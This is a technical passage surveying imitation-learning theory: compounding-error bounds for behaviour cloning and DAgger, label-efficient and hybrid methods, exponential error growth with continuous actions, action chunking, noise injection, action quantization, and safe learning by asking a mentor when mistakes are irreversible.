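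But the comparison makes the log loss look better than it is, because it sums the log-loss shortfall over the whole drive and averages the other shortfall over the steps. A log-loss shortfall of ε at every step adds up to Tε per drive, which brings back the factor of T. For the two-state clone, the shortfall is 0.01 per step and 3 per drive, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A similar problem arises when Π does not contain the expert. If the best policy in Π has a per-step error of ε on the expert's states, the 0-1 loss bound contains the term RTε, which is tight in general. Foster and colleagues keep T out of the log-loss bound only by measuring the mismatch over whole drives. For a 300-step drive, if the best policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, this mismatch is 300 × ln(1/0.99), or about 3. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a probability of about 0.99997 per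 step. The bound without T is therefore meaningful only if some policy in Π can reproduce the expert over an entire drive.

Neural networks form infinite policy classes, so the theory replaces |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to a precision that increases with T. This adds only a logarithmic dependence on T if the class has a fixed number of parameters, but the dependence can be polynomial for richer classes.

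### One shared policy or one policy per step

The log-loss bound is consistent with the lower bound of order |S|T²/n, which applies when the clone can use a different table of actions at each step. In that case ln|Π| = T|S|·ln|A|, so with R = T the log-loss bound is of order |S|T²·ln|A|/n, which matches the lower bound apart from the factor ln|A|. If the clone uses the same table at every step, then ln|Π| = |S|·ln|A| whatever the horizon, and the log-loss bound is of order |S|T·ln|A|/n.

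In the task with the ditch, a separate coin decided the right action at each step, so a recording of step 5 was useless at step 250. A driver on a straight road reacts to a drift towards the shoulder the same way at both steps, so a single policy can learn from all 300 steps of a drive. Researchers call this parameter sharing, and the term also covers policies that behave differently at different steps but use the same weights throughout, such as the transformers in language models. Sharing does not always keep the policy class small, because a longer task can need a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues found this when they trained a network to close brackets in the right order.

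DAgger's advantage depends on the same distinction. For a version of DAgger with log loss, the bound is u/n times the sum of the log sizes of the policy classes at the T steps. The table continues the example with T = R = 100, n = 1,000 and u = 1, and a policy class of log size 10 at each step.

| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Log size of the whole class | 10 | 1,000 |
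| Bound for cloning with the log loss | 1 | 100 |
| Bound for DAgger | 1 | 1 |

Interaction therefore helps a lot when every step has its own policy and recovery is easy. With a shared policy and a cost at every step, DAgger's bound is lower than cloning's only if u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters. In that setting, the old argument that interaction replaces T² with T is no longer convincing.

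### A limit for interactive learners

Foster and colleagues showed that interactive methods cannot, in general, beat the log-loss bound for shared policies. Their proof uses a task with only two states and two candidate experts. Almost every drive starts in the ordinary state, but with a probability of about 1/n it starts in the rare state. No action leads from one state to the other. Both experts act alike in the ordinary state, but in the rare state one always steers left and the other always steers right. Every step with the wrong action incurs a penalty of 1.

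If the probability of the rare state is exactly 1/n, all n training drives miss it with probability about 0.37. The learner then has no information about which expert it is copying. Whatever it does in the rare state, it has an expected cost there of at least T/2 for one of the two experts. Its expected extra cost for that expert is therefore at least 0.37 × 1/n × T/2, or about 0.18T/n. This bound holds even though Π has only two members, recovery is immediate (u = 1) and the learner knows the dynamics. Being able to query the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't ask about a state it never reaches.

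The limit applies to the worst task, and Foster and colleagues also constructed tasks where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. One is the two-state task with an extra state that reveals which expert is in charge. The expert never goes there, so the recordings don't show it, and DAgger doesn't deliberately visit it. A learner that does needs only a few drives.

Another of their examples lasts two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the correct second action is easy to learn. Cloning must master the pattern, and it needs more drives when the pattern is more complicated. DAgger can make mistakes at the first step and learn to correct them at the second, so the number of drives it needs doesn't depend on the pattern. The authors call these constructions somewhat contrived, and they don't show how often such benefits occur in practice.

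### Experts who choose at random

For an expert who varies its actions, the steps that use ρ fail, because even two copies of the expert would often disagree with each other. Foster and colleagues instead use a quantity σ², which measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the cost. At each step, take the variance of the expected remaining cost over the actions the expert might choose, and then add up the average variances over the drive. With constants and some logarithms dropped, cloning with the log loss has an extra cost of at most

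√(σ²·ln|Π|/n) + R·ln|Π|/n

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. The variance σ² is at most R², so with T = R = 100, ln|Π| = 10 and n = 1,000, the first term can be as large as 10, ten times the second. When the first term is that large, the number of drives needed for a given extra cost grows with T², even for a shared policy. A matching lower bound holds for interactive learners too.

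The situation is better if no single action changes the expected total cost by more than v in either direction. Then σ² is at most v²T, and in the example the first term is also 1 when v = 1. When the driver passes an obstacle on the left or the right at random, the choice raises ε but adds nothing to σ² if both sides have the same expected cost.

The first term shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the expected gap of the table-based clone shrank like log(n)/n. Both results are correct because the 1/√n rate applies to a single training set and the log(n)/n rate to the average over many. Recorded frequencies are as likely to favour good actions as bad ones, so a clone can turn out better or worse than its expert. These differences largely cancel on average, but not for a single clone. In the lower bound, the loss of order σ/√n occurs with probability at least 1/8. Foster and colleagues consider the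 faster average rate a peculiarity of small tables and unlikely to hold for general classes.

### Paying for labels by the state

All the counts so far are in drives, and an interactive learner gets a label for every step of each drive. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that the drive is the wrong unit when experts find it laborious to label whole drives. They count labelled states instead. A state and action from an ordinary demonstration counts as 1, and a label given on request counts as C, which is at least 1.

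Their algorithm, Stagger, is a variant of DAgger that asks for one label per drive. In each round, the current policy drives, the algorithm picks one state of that drive at random, and the expert labels it. An online learning method then updates the policy. The final policy picks one member of the sequence at random for each drive. If the expert is deterministic and Π contains it, the extra cost after m labels is at most

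uT·(ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same money, the company could record Cm/T complete demonstrations. By the log-loss bound, cloning would then have an extra cost of order RT·ln|Π|/(Cm). Stagger has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u.

In the example with T = R = 100, ln|Π| = 10 and u = 1, cloning reaches a bound of 1 with 1,000 demonstrations, which contain 100,000 labels. Stagger reaches the same bound with 1,000 labels, one from each of 1,000 drives. If a requested label costs the same as a demonstrated one (C = 1), Stagger costs a hundredth as much as cloning. The two methods cost the same at C = 100.

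The two-state task shows why Stagger needs fewer labels. A drive that starts in the rare state stays there, so one label from it gives as much information as 100. Counting drives instead of labels hides this redundancy. On this task, any learner that has only recordings has an extra cost of at least order T/n, which is T² divided by the number of recorded states, while Stagger's extra cost is of order T divided by the number of labels. Stagger's advantage is therefore more than a difference between two upper bounds.

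In practice, C depends on the expert. A person steering at five actions a second produces a label every 0.2 seconds. If the same person needs ten seconds to judge an unfamiliar scene, C is 50. For a 300-step drive with R = 300 and u = 3, the two methods would need the same expert time at C = 100, so at C = 50 Stagger's guarantee is twice as good. With u = 10 they would need the same time at C = 30, so demonstrations are the better choice. If a mistake is permanent, so that u is as large as R, Stagger has no advantage at any value of C.

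Li and Zhang also combine the two sources of data in Warm-Stagger, which discards every policy that contradicts the recorded demonstrations and runs Stagger on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the guarantees for each source alone, although the part for demonstrations may depend on the larger class in which every step has its own policy. They conjecture that this dependence is unnecessary.

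The combination can do far better than either source alone. In their example, a car drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. The expert's car occasionally moves onto a safe slope, and the expert then returns to the edge. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area, which the expert never visits but could leave immediately.

- Cloning never sees the rest area, so a clone that makes one mistake on the slope stays there for the rest of the drive. To avoid this, it needs recordings of nearly every state on the slope.
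- Stagger starts without demonstrations, and its early policies fall off the cliff before they have seen much of the edge.
- Warm-Stagger learns the edge from a few demonstrations. A handful of its own drives then take it to the rest area, where it asks the expert how to leave.

With |S| states, Warm-Stagger matches the expert after about |S|/T demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a constant number of labels. Cloning can still have a cost higher than the expert's by order T after a number of demonstrations proportional to |S|, and so can Stagger after a number of labels proportional to T|S|.

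Li and Zhang count labels but not the learner's own drives. With one label per drive, 100,000 labels take 100,000 drives, which is easy in a simulator but probably impractical on a road. Their guarantees also cover only discrete actions, so they don't apply to continuous steering angles.

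## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

The bound T²ε is useless for continuous actions such as steering angles and joint torques, because a learner almost never matches the expert's number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which the expert's action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number. From n noiseless examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but its expected 0-1 error is still 1. The log-loss bound fails too, because every drive then contains a disagreement.

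Theories of continuous actions instead measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The training error Δ is the root-mean-square of this distance on the expert's states, summed over the T steps. The cost of a step still lies between 0 and 1, but these theories assume that a small change in the state or action changes the cost only slightly. This rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the lane marking.

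The two-car proof depends on when the first disagreement occurs, and with continuous actions that is the first step of every drive. The size of later errors depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges earlier ones.

### Systems that shrink errors and systems that enlarge them

Let x be a car's distance from the middle of the lane, and suppose it changes by the rule

x_{t+1} = r·x_t + a_t

Two such cars start in the same place and receive the same actions, except that one car's action is always 0.01 larger. Each step multiplies the gap between them by r and then adds 0.01.

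| Factor r | Gap after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With r = 0.9, old errors shrink toward zero and the gap never exceeds 0.1. With r = 1.1, every old error keeps growing, and the gap after 100 steps is more than 100 times the gap after 50.

A system is exponentially stable if there are constants M ≥ 1 and r < 1 such that any two runs satisfy

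gap at step t + 1 ≤ M·rᵗ·(gap at the start) + the sum over k = 1, …, t of M·r^(t−k)·(gap between the actions at step k)

The definition applies both in open loop, where the actions are fixed in advance, and in closed loop, where a policy reacts to the state and the gaps are disturbances added to its actions. The car with r = 1.1 is unstable in open loop, but if an expert always steers by −0.6x, the factor becomes 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 and the closed loop is stable.

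Suppose the closed loop with the learner in charge is stable with constants M and r, and the learner's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Simchowitz and colleagues then prove that

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ M(2 + L)/(1 − r) × Δ

With M = 1, r = 0.9 and L = 1, the extra cost is at most 30Δ, however long the drive. The factor multiplying Δ corresponds to the recovery cost u in DAgger's bound, except that Δ is measured on the expert's states. But a learner trained on recordings of a stable expert can still have an unstable closed loop.

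### Exponential error in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy simple if it depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary neural network with smooth activation functions, trained on squared error, is an example.

They construct a family of tasks that look easy. The dynamics are smooth and exponentially stable in open loop, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the expert's closed loop is stable too. With n demonstrations, a learner can bring the training error down to some e_n, which falls as a power of n. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, some task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

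1.05^T × e_n

up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and how curved the policies may be. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300. In the older bound, T²ε, the corresponding factor on the summed error is only T.

The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, as long as it can't try anything out in the real system. It covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and methods that know the cost function. The large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so a few unusual drives don't explain them.

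### Two systems with the same recordings

The construction uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, y and z, and an action for each coordinate. With one choice of the free parameter, they are:

- System A: y becomes 1.2y + 0.3z + a_y, and z becomes −0.3y + 0.6z + a_z.
- System B: y becomes −0.95y + 0.3z + a_y, and z becomes 0.6z + a_z.

Both systems are stable without control input. In system A, a positive y pushes z down, and z then pulls y back. In system B, y changes sign at each step and slowly shrinks.

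The expert for system A uses a_y = −1.2y − 0.3z and a_z = 0.3y. The expert for system B uses a_y = 0.95y − 0.3z and a_z = 0. Each expert brings y to zero in one step, and z is then multiplied by 0.6 at each step.

Every recording has y = 0, so the expert's actions are a_y = −0.3z and a_z = 0 in both systems, and the recordings are identical. They show how the expert responds to z but not to y. Near zero, a smooth policy is nearly linear, so a learner that copies the recordings plays a_y = −0.3z + g·y for some number g. Each step then multiplies y by 1.2 + g in system A and by g − 0.95 in system B.

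For errors in y to shrink, g must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B. No value satisfies both. With the best compromise, g = −0.125, errors grow by 7.5 per cent per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps.

A learner that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would not copy the expert. Copying the expert means setting a_y = −0.3z, which creates the instability by cancelling the pull of z on y that kept system A stable.

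The growth has to start from a small error in y, and the learner could fit these straight-line responses exactly. So half of the drives start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and takes the system exactly to zero. The learner gets this function slightly wrong and arrives with a small nonzero y. The recordings don't show what to do next, because the expert never arrives with that error.

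If the company knew it had system A, it would choose g between −2.2 and −0.2. More generally, a learner that knows the dynamics can consider only policies that make the closed loop stable, and the bound with the factor M(2 + L)/(1 − r) then applies. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may take a lot of computation. If the learner does not know the dynamics, a stable expert helps little, because the expert's policy stabilises the real system but may destabilise another system that fits the recordings.

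### Policies that escape the construction

A one-dimensional example shows why each condition on simple policies matters. The deviation x becomes either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, and the learner doesn't know which. A fixed response a = g·x changes x by a factor of 1.1 + g or g − 1.1, and at least one of these is 1.1 or more in size. Other policies do better:

- A policy with a clock plays −1.1x at odd steps and 1.1x at even steps. The wrong choice multiplies the deviation by 2.2, and the right one sets it to zero, so the deviation is gone after two steps.
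- A policy that picks one of these actions by a fair coin flip has the same chance of success at every step. A deviation of 0.001 needs nine wrong guesses in a row to exceed 1, which has a probability of 1 in 512.
- A policy can choose between the actions according to the size of the deviation. This rule is deterministic and needs no clock, but it jumps infinitely often near zero.

The coin flip depends on the state because the size of the random action grows with x. Noise of a fixed size doesn't have this effect.

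These policies also get around the two-system construction, but they were designed specifically for it. Simchowitz and colleagues still prove a weaker lower bound for a wide class of random policies whose average actions are smooth, using a cost that gives more weight to the largest errors. Under this bound, the error either grows like 1.05^T or falls more slowly than the training error as the number of recordings grows.

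### Unstable systems and well-spread recordings

If the dynamics are unstable in open loop, the worst-case error grows exponentially for every algorithm that learns from the expert's recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^T × e_n, which grows until it reaches a constant. The bound holds even if the policies are random, discontinuous or use the whole history of the drive. Ignoring constants, a training error of one millionth becomes an error of order 1 after 20 steps, or four seconds at five actions per second.

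The proof requires a state with at least 52 dimensions for T = 300, and this minimum grows with the logarithm of T. The one-dimensional example is also unstable, but a policy can control it by using the time step or randomizing its actions.

The same paper has a positive result for recordings that are well spread. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a smooth probability density over all directions of the state space, with little probability near the edge of the region they cover. The expert must keep the closed loop stable, and both policies must be smooth and deterministic. If Δ is small enough, the extra cost of plain cloning is then at most of order

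T × (Δ + √p)/(1 − r)²

where p is the probability near the edge, and the hidden factors include the dimension of the state. Since Δ adds up T errors, the cost again grows with T² for a given average error. The dynamics may be unstable in open loop. In the two-system task, the recordings have no spread in y at all, so the result doesn't apply. Gusts that pushed the system off y = 0 would show how the expert responds, and a learner could then tell the systems apart.

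### Predicting several actions at once

In action chunking, a robot carries out ℓ predicted actions before it observes again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can stop errors from growing exponentially when the dynamics are stable in open loop. In the two-system task, errors grew because the learner reacted to its own deviation at every step. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the stable system shrinks the deviation.

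Suppose, as a simplification, that the policy's reaction to each new observation enlarges the deviation up to tenfold, and the system then multiplies it by 0.9 at each step. With chunks of ℓ steps, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next if 10 × 0.9^ℓ is below 1, which takes 22 steps. If the reaction can enlarge the deviation a hundredfold, 44 steps are enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement.

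The theorem gives a total squared error along the drive of at most a constant times the squared training error. The constant doesn't depend on T, but the theorem has several conditions:

- The real system is exponentially stable in open loop.
- The robot carries out enough of the predicted actions before it looks again. Predicting 22 actions and using only the first doesn't help.
- The predicted actions are those that some policy would take in some model of the system, and that policy and model form a stable closed loop. The model may be inaccurate.

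Zhang and colleagues count the last condition as a limitation and leave open how best to enforce it in training.

Chunking can make compounding error worse if the system is unstable in open loop. With r = 1.1, an error at the start of a chunk grows about eightfold over 22 steps without feedback. Robot arms often avoid this problem because the policy only sets a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. An error in one target then fades as the next targets arrive. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking hurt performance.

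This theory uses a single shrinking factor for the whole task. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) objects that errors may evolve differently when an arm is in contact with an object than when it moves freely, and reports that clearly stable states are rare in simulated manipulation tasks. Chunking may also succeed for reasons other than stability. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) find that policies acting on delayed observations often perform as well as chunked ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking can help even when the expert reacts only to the current state, but their proof does not show how much of chunking's benefit on real robots comes from this effect.

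### Adding noise to the expert's actions

When the system is unstable, the recordings have to change, for instance through noise in the expert's actions. Since the noise should resemble the mistakes of a final policy that doesn't exist yet, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, adjust it in rounds:

1. Record some drives with the current noise, and train a policy on all the recordings so far.
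2. Compare this policy's actions with the expert's on the recorded states, and give the new noise the same covariance, so that it is large where the policy errs most.
3. Rescale the noise so that its expected total squared size over a drive equals a guess at the final policy's total error.
4. Return to the first step with the new noise.

The guess in step 3 sets the overall size of the noise, and the trained policy affects only how the noise is divided among the actions. If steering is the only action and the company expects a total squared error of 1,200 square degrees over 300 steps, the noise has a variance of 4 square degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, whatever errors the trained policy makes.

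For losses between 0 and 1, Laskey and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss on its own drives differs from its loss on the noisy expert's drives by at most T√(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of drives. This justifies adding noise that makes the expert's drives look more like the learner's. They assume that the noise does not change how the expert acts, but acknowledge that this may not hold for people. They also expect no gain from the noise if the policy can match the expert perfectly and has enough data.

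Zhang and colleagues use a simpler method that adds noise of one fixed size, σ, in every direction. The company records some drives without noise and the rest with it, then trains once on both. The unstable car with r = 1.1 shows why this works. If every drive starts at x = 0, clean recordings contain only x = 0 and a = 0, and a policy with any slope fits them, but the closed loop is stable only if the slope lies between −2.1 and −0.1. With noise, the recordings also contain states at a distance of about σ from the middle, where the expert plays −0.6x. A learner whose actions there are wrong by δ has an error of about δ/σ in its slope. Its closed loop is stable if the slope error is below 0.5, so larger noise makes the slope easier to learn.

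With equal shares of clean and noisy drives, the total squared error along the learner's drive is at most of order

(T/σ²) × (total squared training error on the mixed recordings)

The expert's closed loop must be stable, though the dynamics may be unstable in open loop. The dynamics and both policies must be smooth, and the noise must be small enough for linear approximations to hold near the expert's path.

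Two details of the recipe affect the guarantee. The recorded label is the action the expert intended, since the executed action includes noise that the learner should not copy. The data also includes clean drives, because noise shifts the average path when a policy is curved. Zhang and colleagues give two policies that a learner can distinguish from a single clean drive, but that can be indistinguishable from noisy drives when the action has many dimensions. Any learner trained only on the noisy drives then has a squared error of at least order σ⁴ for one of them.

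The noise enters the system through the actions, as the learner's mistakes do, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions in which those mistakes would grow fastest. The recordings therefore don't need to cover every direction, whereas the result for well-spread data requires them to.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated, adaptive queries to an expert. The theorem supports this when the system is smooth, the expert can recover from the noise, and the policy class can fit the expert with an error that is small relative to σ. They leave to future work whether interaction has any further benefit. They also warn that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

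### Rounding actions to a finite set

Another response is to make the actions discrete. Many recent robot policies use transformers, which choose from a finite list of symbols, so engineers divide each action's range into bins and train the policy to predict a bin. If 60 equal bins cover angles from −30 to 30 degrees and each bin stands for its midpoint, the largest rounding error, ε_q, is half a degree. The policy can again match the expert exactly, by choosing the same bin, and can be trained with the log loss, but recording more drives does not reduce the rounding error.

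*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses how the two errors combine. Its main upper bounds are below, with constants dropped.

| Conditions | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Exponential stability; the probabilities of the bins change gradually with the state | T√(ln\|Π\|/n) + T²ε_q |
| Deterministic expert who reacts weakly; equal bins; the state error depends on the largest past action error | T·ln\|Π\|/n + Tε_q |
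| Exponential stability; the learner also fits a model of the system from a class 𝓜 | T√((ln\|Π\| + ln\|𝓜\|)/n) + Tε_q |

The first bound has a factor of T² because rounding moves the car to a slightly different state, where the learner has a small chance of picking a different bin. This can happen at any of the T steps, and the consequences can last for the rest of the drive.

For a deterministic expert, the T² term disappears if three conditions all hold. First, the state error at any step must depend only on the largest action error so far, not on the sum of all errors. Exponential stability guarantees this: with M = 1 and r = 0.9, action errors of at most e can move the state by at most 10e. Second, the bins must have a fixed maximum rounding error. Third, the expert's action must change slowly enough with the state that the deviation doesn't amplify itself. In this example, L must be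 below 0.1, so a one-unit shift in the state must change the expert's action by less than a tenth of a unit. A driver who corrects drifts firmly would exceed this limit.

The version with a model avoids this limit. The learner runs its policy inside the learned model, starting from the real initial state, and carries out the resulting actions in the real system without observing the states they lead to. The policy therefore acts only on simulated states that should resemble the expert's, and exponential stability limits the effect of the rounding errors. However, an accurate model of a 300-step drive may be hard to learn, and ln|𝓜| may grow with T. Cao and Xie suggest using the model over shorter stretches, as in action chunking.

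Some systems learn the list of representative actions from data to keep the average rounding error on the expert's actions small. Cao and Xie construct a task where this approach has an average rounding error of order ε_q but an extra cost that is a constant fraction of T. This happens even though the dynamics are exponentially stable, the expert is deterministic and never changes its action abruptly, and the recordings are unlimited. Equal bins prevent such failures because nearby angles always get nearby representatives.

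Their lower bounds are of order T(1/n + ε_q) for deterministic experts and T(1/√n + ε_q) for experts who vary their actions. The bounds hold even for systems in which a state error never exceeds the error in the first action, but they apply only to learners that build the policy for each step from recordings up to that step. The Tε_q term matches the upper bound for the method with a model. When the expert varies its actions and the policy acts directly on the real state, the bounds leave open whether the performance loss from rounding grows with T or T².

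## Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a mistake cannot be undone, the recovery cost u is about T, and DAgger's bound, uTε, is no better than behaviour cloning's. For a 300-step drive with ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 0.9 if the expert can undo any mistake within three steps, and 90 if mistakes cannot be undone. A policy with a 0.001 chance of destroying the car at each step will do so in about 26 per cent of such drives.

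An error rate measured on the learner's own states can hide an irreversible mistake, because a learner that has driven a car off a cliff can easily match the expert's actions from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a similar flaw in some guarantees for reinforcement learning. If a learner is compared with a reference policy only in the states the learner reaches, it can make a disastrous mistake at the start and still count as successful.

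Guarantees about average performance also allow disasters during training. DAgger's proof requires only that average regret approach zero. Suppose a learner wrecks 100 cars in its first 10,000 drives and 1,000 cars in its first million. The share of drives that end in a wreck falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the average improves even though the learner has wrecked 900 more cars. These wrecks matter little in a video game, which can be restarted after each one.

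In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda observe that all earlier formal work on imitation learning assumed that the learner could restart after a mistake. They give the example of a program that imitates a software company's sales representative by email. The company can't restart its relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might want.

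### Asking before acting

In DAgger's simplest version, the learner carries out its own action, and the expert's label only improves later policies. Alternatively, the learner can stop in an unfamiliar situation and let the expert choose the action, which prevents the mistake as well as correcting the policy.

A learner that can make irreversible mistakes needs some outside help or prior knowledge. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that knows nothing else can't tell them apart, and trying either one is irreversible. Letting the learner abstain helps only in some cases. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a learner that can abstain but has no mentor. If every situation it meets is far from the familiar ones, it cannot explore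 safely, and no algorithm can make its average regret approach zero.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen and colleagues' learner starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. The list may be infinite, and each model has a starting weight. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a model gains weight if it gave a high probability to what the demonstrator did.
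2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the smallest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With the remaining probability, θ, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose one kept model of a driver gives probabilities of 0.9 for holding straight and 0.1 for steering left, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3. The learner uses the lower probability for each action, so it holds straight with probability 0.7, steers left with probability 0.1 and hands control to the driver with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one model were certain that the driver would brake and the other that she would hold straight, the lower probability for each action would be zero and the learner would always hand over control.

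This rule keeps rare events rare as long as the true model is among those kept. The learner then picks any given action itself with at most the demonstrator's probability, and hand-overs add at most θ times that probability. The action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and an action the demonstrator never takes doesn't occur. The factors of 1 + θ multiply over a drive. If θ never exceeds 0.01, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has at most about a 20-in-a-million chance over 300 steps.

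The rule would be useless if the learner handed over all the time. Let |A| be the number of actions and w the starting weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, however long the learner runs, is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

Since this sum is finite, hand-overs become rarer, although they may never stop. The expected number of hand-overs over T steps is at most T^(2/3) × s^(1/3).

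The learner keeps the true model among its candidates for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α makes the learner less likely to discard the true model but greatly weakens the bound on hand-overs, since dividing α by ten multiplies s by a thousand.

The theorem's bound is very large even for a small problem. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 7 × 10¹². The learner could then have a hand-over probability of 0.1 or more for about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 46 million years at five steps a second. The chance that it discards the true model at some point could still be as high as 10 per cent.

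The paper's bound on unlikely events is just as loose. If an event has probability p under the demonstrator, its probability under the learner, counting only runs in which the true model is never discarded, is at most roughly T²s/(ln(1/p))³ when p is extremely small. In the same example, with T = 300, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about 1 in 10^376,000. The result shows that a learner can start knowing nothing, never restart and still keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely, but it doesn't give a usable safety margin.

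In a toy problem, the learner did far better than the bound. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four features at random with probabilities that suit each client. A client leaves after receiving recommendations clearly drawn from the wrong probabilities. The learner started with about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it handed over to the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed recommendations at only three-eighths of the steps, so the agent still made about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

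The theorems assume that the list of models contains the true one. This assumption is mild in principle, because the list could include every computer program that outputs a policy, with smaller weights for longer programs. But a complicated demonstrator would then have a tiny starting weight w, which makes s enormous. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w, which is needed to choose α. They also concede that in practice a computational model will always differ somewhat from a human demonstrator. If the true model is missing from the list, all the kept models may agree on a wrong action, and the learner will take it without asking.

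The bound on unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Its advantage over DAgger's guarantee is that it doesn't depend on a limit to the cost of a step. Its proponents argue that people take care to keep the worst events extremely rare, so a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should cause much more alarm than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Under a bound on average cost, with each step's cost capped at 1, the two increases count nearly the same.

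### Staying close to what a mentor has shown

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of weighted models with a measure of distance between situations. At step t, let m_t be the chance that the learner's action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

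which is the chance of getting through all T steps. A chance of 0.999 at every step gives a product of 0.74 over 300 steps and only 0.05 over 3,000. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, and the total regret has to approach zero as T grows. The learner never observes m_t, since a driver who gets round a bend safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was. It learns only by asking the mentor, whose action then takes effect.

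The central assumption, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from one situation to another at distance r lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r, compared with the mentor's action in the second situation. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1-millimetre one.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps at which the learner asks the mentor falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and sets the right action in each one independently. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the learner never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake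 adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too rich. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
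- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. In this case, the situations must also be somewhat random, so that an opponent can't pick them exactly.

The algorithm uses a standard online learning method that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at a few random steps, and also whenever the mentor hasn't chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The online learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. When a single number describes each situation, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1 per cent.

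If n numbers describe a situation, the questions grow in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again apart from logarithms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later reduced this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With constants and logarithms dropped, the two rates give these numbers of questions in a million steps:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
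| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

The share of steps on which the learner asks a question approaches zero, but very slowly when n is large. With n = 10, halving that share takes about four million times as many steps, even at the better rate. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee has little practical use for a car unless a much shorter description captures everything that affects safety. The learner needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, though it doesn't need to know the shorter description.

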